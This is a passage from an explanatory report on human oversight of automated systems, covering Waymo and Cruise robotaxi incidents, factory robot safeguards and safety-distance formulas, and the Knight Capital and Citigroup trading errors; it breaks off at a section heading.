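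The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness for the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

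## Driverless taxis: people who answer from a remote office

The drivers in Tempe and Key Largo could both reach a brake pedal. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, and the people who help it work in an office that may be on another continent. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads this business in the United States. Its remote workers answer questions from the software. They don't approve the car's ordinary driving or monitor it so they can intervene. If the car has to wait for an answer, the worker is in the loop for that one decision. Otherwise, Waymo relies on limits set in advance, such as which roads its cars may use, and on managers who can suspend the service.

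### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link. In remote assistance, a person gives the software information or advice, and the software does the driving.

Delay matters much more when remote staff drive a car than when they advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres in that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way lag of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American offices and 250 for those abroad. Waymo considers this acceptable because the car avoids collisions without remote help.

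Seven companies, including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026), explained in letters to Senator Markey what their remote workers may do. Aurora's workers can only advise. Tesla's can drive a robotaxi as a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less and going no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

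### One question about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to stop, and it did. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the software then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

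While the car waited, several human drivers passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the car also drove past, without a crash, while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

A car may keep moving while it waits for a worker's answer, and its software can still brake or steer away from danger. Waymo says in its letter that workers answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker replies. If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to pull over.

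The software also determines how the car uses the answer. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible for a suggested path, because the car can check it against what its sensors detect. In one Waymo video, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. In Austin, however, the software requested help because it could not determine a fact with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

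Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, and asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to it. The worker was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented this error, but a second opinion might have. Waymo could keep a car stopped for a school bus until two workers independently agree that it may go, since waiting longer would do little harm.

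### Seventy workers and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker, and fewer when some cars were parked. Half the workers were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with police.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote workers abroad. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, though Waymo trains them on the road rules in the places where its cars operate. It also retests all its remote workers every six months.

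None of the companies would tell Markey how often workers step in. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that a raw count would mislead because many of the cars' questions resolve themselves. Counting only the answers that changed what a car did would avoid that problem. Without such a count, outsiders cannot tell how much of a driverless car's performance depends on people.

### The San Francisco power failure

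On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, that a car that has sent such a request waits until a worker handles it. The worker's confirmation is therefore a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

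For the first few hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began clearing its cars off the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

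Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of these. The company at first refused to release the figure, claiming it was confidential. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

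City staff struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called a hearing on the outage, contrasted that wait with the legal limit of 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him. The lights had been failing since noon, and Waymo had started bringing some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power. It could have suspended the service before the requests piled up. Waymo says it didn't because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and because the electricity company's estimates for restoring power were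 too optimistic.

### Why a queue grows so quickly

In normal traffic, cars run into confusing scenes at different times, so their questions arrive at a fairly steady rate. But a power failure gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Suppose 70 workers (a real figure; the others here are invented) can each answer two questions a minute, or 140 in total. If 100 questions arrive each minute on a normal day, the workers are busy 71% of the time and most cars get an answer almost immediately.

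Now suppose dark signals add 80 questions a minute. If $\lambda$ is the number arriving per minute, $\mu$ the number the staff can answer and $t$ the minutes since the surge began, the backlog $B$ and the wait $W$ for a car that has just joined the queue are:

$$B=(\lambda-\mu)t=(180-140)\times 10=400 \qquad W=\frac{B}{\mu}=\frac{400}{140}\approx 2.9\ \text{minutes}$$

After ten minutes of demand 80% above normal, the wait for an answer has grown from almost nothing to nearly three minutes. If all cities share one queue, a car in Phoenix that sends an unrelated request waits just as long. Once demand returns to normal, the staff can clear only 40 backlogged requests a minute, so the backlog takes another ten minutes to disappear.

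A car waiting for help can also block others. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if each request goes to whichever worker is available and each worker sees only one car's problem.

A company can hire more staff, have its cars ask less often or put fewer cars on the road. In the example, 20 more workers would have stopped the queue from growing, but they would have had little to do on other days. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote workers are and can reduce the number of available taxis when the workers are overloaded. This limit is set in advance and works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the surge.

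Waymo has mainly reduced the number of questions its cars send to remote workers. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars need fewer confirmations to cross dark intersections, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. This should prevent another such traffic jam, but it also means that people check fewer crossings. That could make crossings more dangerous, depending on how often workers used to answer "no", which Waymo has not published.

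### The Cruise collision

A driverless taxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance, but moving it can be worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side impact and, without waiting for a remote worker to approve the move, began to pull over to clear the lane. The woman was underneath the taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again.

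Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, and many companies use it as the fallback when something goes wrong. It is safe only if the software correctly identifies what the car has hit. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to make them remain stopped after more kinds of crash.

After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. The two crashes were very different, but a worker who can see the scene before the car moves again has a chance to notice a person beneath it.

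Cruise met regulators the day after its collision. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video of the collision, but that internet problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Nobody told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. The firm found no proof of deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said it had seen only the part of the video up to the car's first stop. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

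In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later. Regulators depend heavily on the company for evidence about a crash, so Cruise's silence left officials unable to judge whether the remaining cars were safe.

### Fewer injuries, but repeated recalls

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per mile was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

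The main comparison comes from Waymo, and its result depends on which human drivers it uses for comparison. Deaths are also too rare to support a firm conclusion. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, or 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. A count of injuries also leaves out the blocked ambulance and the passed school bus, since neither involved a crash.

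Waymo has recalled cars over several such hazards. In December 2025, a month before the incident in Austin, it recalled 3,067 cars for passing stopped school buses. It also recalled more than 3,000 after cars had driven into standing water. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 because they might drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. These recalls are software updates, so the cars can stay in service.

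Waymo returned to freeways in late July, but its cars entered construction zones again. On 11 November, California's DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Three had driven into a closed work zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company issued another recall on 20 November, over its cars' handling of closed freeway lanes and of intersections where people direct traffic.

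More remote workers would not necessarily have helped. In its June recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo listed "failing to recognize the construction zone" as one possible cause. Remote workers respond to requests from the software, and a construction zone it does not recognise would not prompt a request. They are therefore least useful when the software makes an error but rates its confidence as high. The freeway ban applies whether or not the software detects a problem.

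### From the driver to the company

Traffic law traditionally holds the person behind the wheel responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out when that responsibility moves to a company. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. By that definition, the Uber car in Tempe was not autonomous, and Vasquez would have remained its driver. A Waymo car could qualify, because its remote workers answer questions without standing by to take over.

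Under the Act, a person in position to drive an authorised car is its "user-in-charge". She is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, though she still has duties such as insuring it. If the car signals her to take over and gives her adequate time, responsibility returns to her when that time runs out. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A taxi with no user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for dealing with problems during the journey.

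The 2024 Act requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays injured victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested most of it.

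California has shifted responsibility more gradually. Its vehicle code treats whoever engaged the technology as the operator when the driver's seat is empty, but police had no practical way to ticket a car without a driver. Freedom Bunker reports that under DMV rules adopted in April 2026, police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, and the DMV can restrict part of a fleet's operations. Another state law, AB 1777, governs how companies deal with emergency crews, including requests to keep cars out of an emergency area.

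A traffic citation costs a company of Waymo's size very little. The DMV's power to restrict operations matters more, because it can bar Waymo from freeways without shutting down a service that provides over half a million rides a week on other streets. San Francisco has no such power, although its emergency crews had to move stalled cars in December. Neither the citations nor the freeway ban sets a minimum number of remote workers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, called for regulation of remote operations after the outage. Markey has said he is drafting a federal law on them.

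## Factory robots: safety by distance and automatic stop

Unlike a taxi company, whose cars share the streets with pedestrians, a factory can keep workers away from a robot arm. Engineers set limits in advance on where the arm may go and how close a person may come while it moves. In normal production nobody approves the arm's movements, and safety does not depend on anyone watching them. Workers have an emergency stop button as a backup.

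### Fences, light curtains and stops

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the usual safeguards in its *Technical Manual*. A fence encloses the robot and nearby machinery in a cell. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Where a fence would get in the way, a factory can use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when a hand or body blocks a beam. Pressure mats and laser scanners can detect a person standing inside the cell.

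Opening the gate or breaking a light beam automatically triggers a protective stop. An emergency stop requires someone to notice the danger and press a button, which a worker already pinned by the robot's arm may be unable to reach.

Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. A Category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A Category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on while the control system checks that the machine remains still, so work can resume quickly.

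A limiting device restricts the robot's arm to part of its full reach. OSHA's definition requires the device to be independent of the robot's programs, so a programming mistake cannot send the arm past the limit.

Someone who programs a robot may have to stand inside the fence. The arm must then move no faster than 250 mm per second, and only while she holds a switch in its middle position. If she lets go or clenches her hand in fright, the arm stops. She is in the loop during this work because the arm cannot move unless she holds the switch.

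### How far away is far enough

A light curtain protects nobody if a worker can break the beam and reach the arm before it stops. The machinery standard ISO 13855 therefore sets a minimum distance from the curtain to the nearest point of danger. Banner Engineering's *Safety Distance Calculation Safety Solution Guide* (2025) gives the formula:

$$S = (K \times T) + C$$

$S$ is the distance in millimetres. $K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, usually 1,600 mm per second, a brisk walk. $T$ is the time from when the sensor is triggered until all motion stops. $C$ is an allowance for how far a person can reach through the curtain before it detects her.

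Suppose a curtain has widely spaced beams that detect a body but could let an arm through, so $C$ is 850 mm. The sensor and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The curtain must then be at least 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm from the danger. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, assuming the brakes slow the arm at the same rate at any speed.

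| Setup | Reaction time | Stopping time | Total time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 1,650 mm |
| Slower sensor | 0.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 1,970 mm |
| Arm moving twice as fast | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 2,290 mm |
| Both changes | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 1.1 s | 2,610 mm |

The formula is based on the same reasoning as the inequality between time to act and time to harm. Here a machine acts, so engineers can measure how long it takes and place the curtain far enough away.

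The calculated distance is safe only if its assumptions hold. ISO (2010) leaves running, jumping and falling out of the calculation. A person who runs through the first curtain at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres before the arm stops, which is more than the 1.65 metres available. If worn brakes add 0.1 seconds to the stopping time, the curtain is 160 mm too close. OSHA therefore recommends regular checks of stopping performance and safety distances.

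### People and robots in one space

Some jobs require a person and a robot to work side by side, which rules out a fence. One solution is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops as they approach. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain how to apply it. Because the arm may be moving towards the person, the distance has to include its travel as well as hers. A simplified version is:

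$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the reaction time, $t_s$ is the stopping time and $d_s$ is how far the arm travels while braking. $C$ now also covers errors in measuring positions.

With the same times as before, an arm moving at 1 metre per second and an allowance of 200 mm, the required separation is 800 + 100 + 200 + 200 = 1,300 mm. At 2 metres per second, it is 1,440 + 200 + 800 + 200 = 2,640 mm. Doubling the arm's speed roughly doubles the separation because the person has more time to approach and the arm travels further before it stops.

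Another method allows contact but limits its force and pressure to levels intended to avoid pain. Designers have to consider whether the robot could trap a hand against something, since a free hand can move away. They must also prevent contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat. In a third method, hand guiding, the robot moves only while a worker holds a control and directs it.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the rules for shared workspaces that ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the revision requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in the 2011 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes some of the additions, including continuous monitoring of speed limits and clearer rules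 for what must be active in manual and automatic modes.

The revision also puts more emphasis on the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, the part it handles and its safeguards. This makes sense because even a weak, slow arm is dangerous if it holds a knife. The standard does not cover places open to the public, so a robot that meets it may still not meet the requirements for a shop.

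### A death at Ajin USA

On 18 June 2016, Regina Elsea, aged 20, went into a robot cell at the Ajin USA car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, to help clear a sensor fault. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine. She died the next day.

An interlock disabled the robots when the cell's gate was opened. Ajin's lockout procedure required everyone who entered to hang a personal lock on the open gate, so that nobody could close it and restart the robots while they were inside. In *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a case before OSHRC, the federal commission that hears disputes over safety citations, a judge found that none of the people in the cell, including two supervisors, had hung a lock. The area around the faulty sensor, where Elsea was working, also lacked a second safeguard, a light curtain.

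After a robot killed a worker in 1984, NIOSH, a federal research institute, recommended light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors as a backup to interlocked gates. Such a backup is especially useful when someone is clearing a fault, because the robot may restart as soon as it receives the signal it has been waiting for. OSHA describes another accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor, and the robot resumed its program and hit the worker.

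Ajin's managers had known about the problem since at least October 2014, when one of them warned by email that some managers condoned skipping lockout. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells at least five times without locking out, in front of supervisors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Nobody was hurt those times, which may have made the locks seem unnecessary.

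The company pleaded guilty to a willful safety violation. A court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate, and put it on probation for three years. The commission's judge also upheld most of the citations, with penalties of more than $1.3 million, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023).

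OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies that found many robot accidents happen during programming, testing and maintenance, when workers enter the space that safeguards normally keep clear. A factory can make a robot stop automatically when someone opens the gate, but lockout still depends on workers attaching their locks and supervisors insisting that they do.

### When a learned model chooses the movement

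A conventional robot repeats a program that engineers have tested. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements that may follow a different path each time.

The safety functions can remain separate from the model. A light curtain stops the arm regardless of what the model commands, and a limiting device confines the arm to the same space. The distance calculation for a fenced cell also remains valid, as long as engineers used the arm's longest possible stopping time.

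Force limits are less reliable, because the pressure on a person depends on what the robot is holding. If an arm pushes with 100 newtons through a pad of 500 square millimetres, the pressure is 0.2 newtons per square millimetre. If the model has the arm pick up a screwdriver with a tip of 5 square millimetres, the same force produces 100 times the pressure, which could injure someone even though the arm is within its force limit. OSHA says that even identical robots in one plant need separate risk assessments, because they may handle different parts along different paths. That is hard to do when a model can receive a new task every hour.

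Safety functions also cannot determine whether the task is right. They limit speed and distance, much as a cap on order size limits a trading program's orders without checking whether the orders are sound. A robot could fit a cracked part into a car's brakes without exceeding any limit or triggering a protective stop.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish a model's competence (its ability to choose good actions) from assurance, which covers authorisation, verification, containment and recovery. They argue that success must be checked against evidence from outside the model. In the brake example, a separate camera could inspect the part, but only if someone had anticipated cracks. They conclude from their review that robot experiments have shown what is feasible in bounded settings, but not yet that robots are reliable when left unattended in open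 ones.

### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

An ordinary robot arm is bolted down, and its brakes hold it when the power fails. Engineers call this fail-passive, because losing power leaves the machine in a safe state. A two-legged humanoid robot needs power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the robot would fall uncontrollably without power, so the test cell it describes does not use a Category 0 emergency stop, which immediately cuts power. The robot instead stops under power, which seems to resemble a Category 1 stop.

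Even a powered stop may fail. According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), pressing the emergency stop has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable posture. The controller can do this reliably from some positions but not others. For example, a robot may stop easily when standing still but fall if stopped in mid-stride.

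This undermines the distance calculation, which depends on a known stopping time. A 1.7-metre-tall robot can also topple onto someone about 1.7 metres away, even if it has stopped walking.

The same paper proposes training a neural network to predict whether the fallback would succeed from the robot's current state. The robot could then avoid positions from which it cannot stop. But this makes a learned model part of the safety function, whereas a conventional cell keeps learned models separate from it. The model's errors could be hard to find if they occur in positions that the training data barely covered.

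Existing standards leave a gap for self-balancing robots in industrial workplaces. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces. According to Novanta, a company involved in the work, an ISO working group began drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage when the text can still change substantially.

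The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they balance on legs or wheels, in workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes homes and robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a workplace. For now, a factory can apply existing standards to the sensors and controls that detect a person near a humanoid and signal it to stop, but no machinery standard governs how a legged robot stops.

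## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022: trading systems that ran on after an error

Trading firms can connect an automatic stop to the software that sends their orders, much as a light curtain stops a robot arm whether or not anyone is watching. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital had no such stop on one of its main systems. In 2022 the London trading arm of Citigroup had several, but lacked one that would have cancelled a mistaken order outright. The software at both firms followed fixed rules rather than learning from data.

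Knight's staff did not approve individual orders and could only interrupt them. At Citigroup, a trader had to approve the sale but, once it had begun, could only interrupt it. Both firms could also set limits in advance.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders before sending them to exchanges. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 each. A counter adds up the shares bought, and the router stops after ten completed child orders.

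The problem began with a function called Power Peg, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight changed where the router's code counted how much of a customer's order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete.

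In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new function instead. Technicians installed the new code in stages, but one of them did not copy it to the last of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing code.

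On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Another Knight system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. The average rates were:

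$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000\ \text{executions}}{45\times 60\ \text{seconds}}\approx 1{,}480\ \text{per second} \qquad \frac{\$460\ \text{million}}{45\ \text{minutes}}\approx \$10.2\ \text{million per minute}$$

Knight's system executed nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. The loss per minute is only a rough guide, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its unwanted positions. It had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

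The error also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors who traded those stocks got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### Forty-five minutes with the positions in view

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the faulty function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody used them after the opening either, when technicians were searching for the cause of the problem.

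When the market opened, senior staff saw on PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, that large positions were building up in one account. The account held positions from several sources, including trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. PMON had no alarms and did not display the limits on each account, so users had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate.

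The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. If they grew at an even pace, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second, too fast for any person to react. A hard block could have reacted in time, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that stopped orders. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss.

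The router traded too fast for anyone to hold the account to $2 million, but its speed does not explain why it was still trading 40 minutes later. Staff noticed the positions almost immediately, and most of the time they took to act went to deciding what to do. If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting the router after 5 minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and after 15 minutes to about $153 million.

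The router, SMARS, carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would also have delayed legitimate customer orders. An employee who ordered a shutdown over a false alarm might have had to explain the delay to customers. Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in a serious incident. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such guidance, they could have stopped the router without first finding the cause.

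Knight's technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a software fault, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers as well. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the same mistake could not have sent any orders to the market.

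### A sale of $58 million entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London trading firm received a client's request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute.

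The firm's order system let traders enter a basket of shares either by its value or by the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price instead. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

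At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to read them all. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could override. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without reading the whole list.

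The most useful warning would have been about the basket's total value, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. Because the price feed was down, that warning showed only that the system could not find the value. It was also at the bottom of the list.

The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This figure was correct and easy to see, so bad design does not explain the whole error.

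The orders went to a program that spreads a sale over the day according to each share's usual trading volume. Seven orders failed because of missing data or closed markets, and the program began executing the other 284 at 8:56:40. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% below its previous close.

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report, expecting a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The report showed a fast-growing position of $800 million in the opposite direction. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the sale at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after it began. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

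### The desks that were supposed to notice

The Citigroup desk that normally monitored orders like these was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. At 8:48 that morning, because of scheduled leave, it handed its work to another desk that mainly monitored trading for outside clients.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts reached the covering desk within six seconds. Each concerned an order worth more than $25 million, and staff could see in the monitoring system that they all came from one trader. The desk did not escalate them. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause, while answering clients who were asking about it too. They learned that Citigroup was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order.

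A separate risk team also monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only eight. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, but got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The Citigroup trader received more warnings than anyone would read, while the risk team received too few to see how large the sale was. Neither set of warnings helped anyone decide whether to intervene. A one-line warning with the basket's value and the trader's name would have come closer to giving them what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

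### What warnings, blocks and people each stopped

The two regulators' accounts make it possible to compare the controls on the same order.

| Control | Type | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft blocks in the first box | Warning | Nothing |
| Total value in the second box | Warning that needed a click | Nothing |
| Limits on the value and number of shares in each order | Hard block | 58 orders, $248 billion |
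| Rejection for missing data or closed markets | Automatic | 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Suspension during selling | Automatic, until staff released the order | 242 orders, $163 billion |
| Covering desk | Human monitoring | Nothing |
| Risk team | Human monitoring | Nothing |
| Trader's own check of the risk report | Human intervention | Whatever was still unsold at 9:10:30 |

Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, although many of the suspended orders had already sold some shares. The remaining 42 orders were worth $24.6 billion, more than 400 times the intended sale. Citigroup could have sold at least another $23 billion of shares that day if the trader had not cancelled these orders and no other control had intervened. Human intervention was therefore still important, but it came from the trader who had made the mistake rather than from the people assigned to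 catch it.

The trader also had time because the program sold the shares on a schedule, at about $100 million a minute. If it had sent all the orders immediately, far more would have reached the market before 9:07.

A suspended order did not resume until a member of staff released it, so the covering desk was in the loop for that decision and its inattention did no harm. An order that only produced an alert continued to sell if nobody responded, so the desk was on the loop for those orders, and its inattention cost the firm money.

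A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented every sale. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. The London desk got one 11 days after the incident, set at $4 billion, which is 69 times the sale the trader intended. If a trader typed an extra zero and turned $58 million into $580 million, the basket would be under that limit and trigger only a warning. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but also interrupt more genuine trades, and the firm would need someone with the time and authority to approve the exceptions.

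Traders may also start to ignore a warning that appears too often. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar box and sent out orders with the wrong price limits. The trader said afterwards that such boxes appeared frequently because of problems with market data. A few months earlier, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether overrides of soft blocks in the order system were appropriate. Without those checks, managers were unlikely to find out that traders had learned to click through the warnings.

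### How limits stop working

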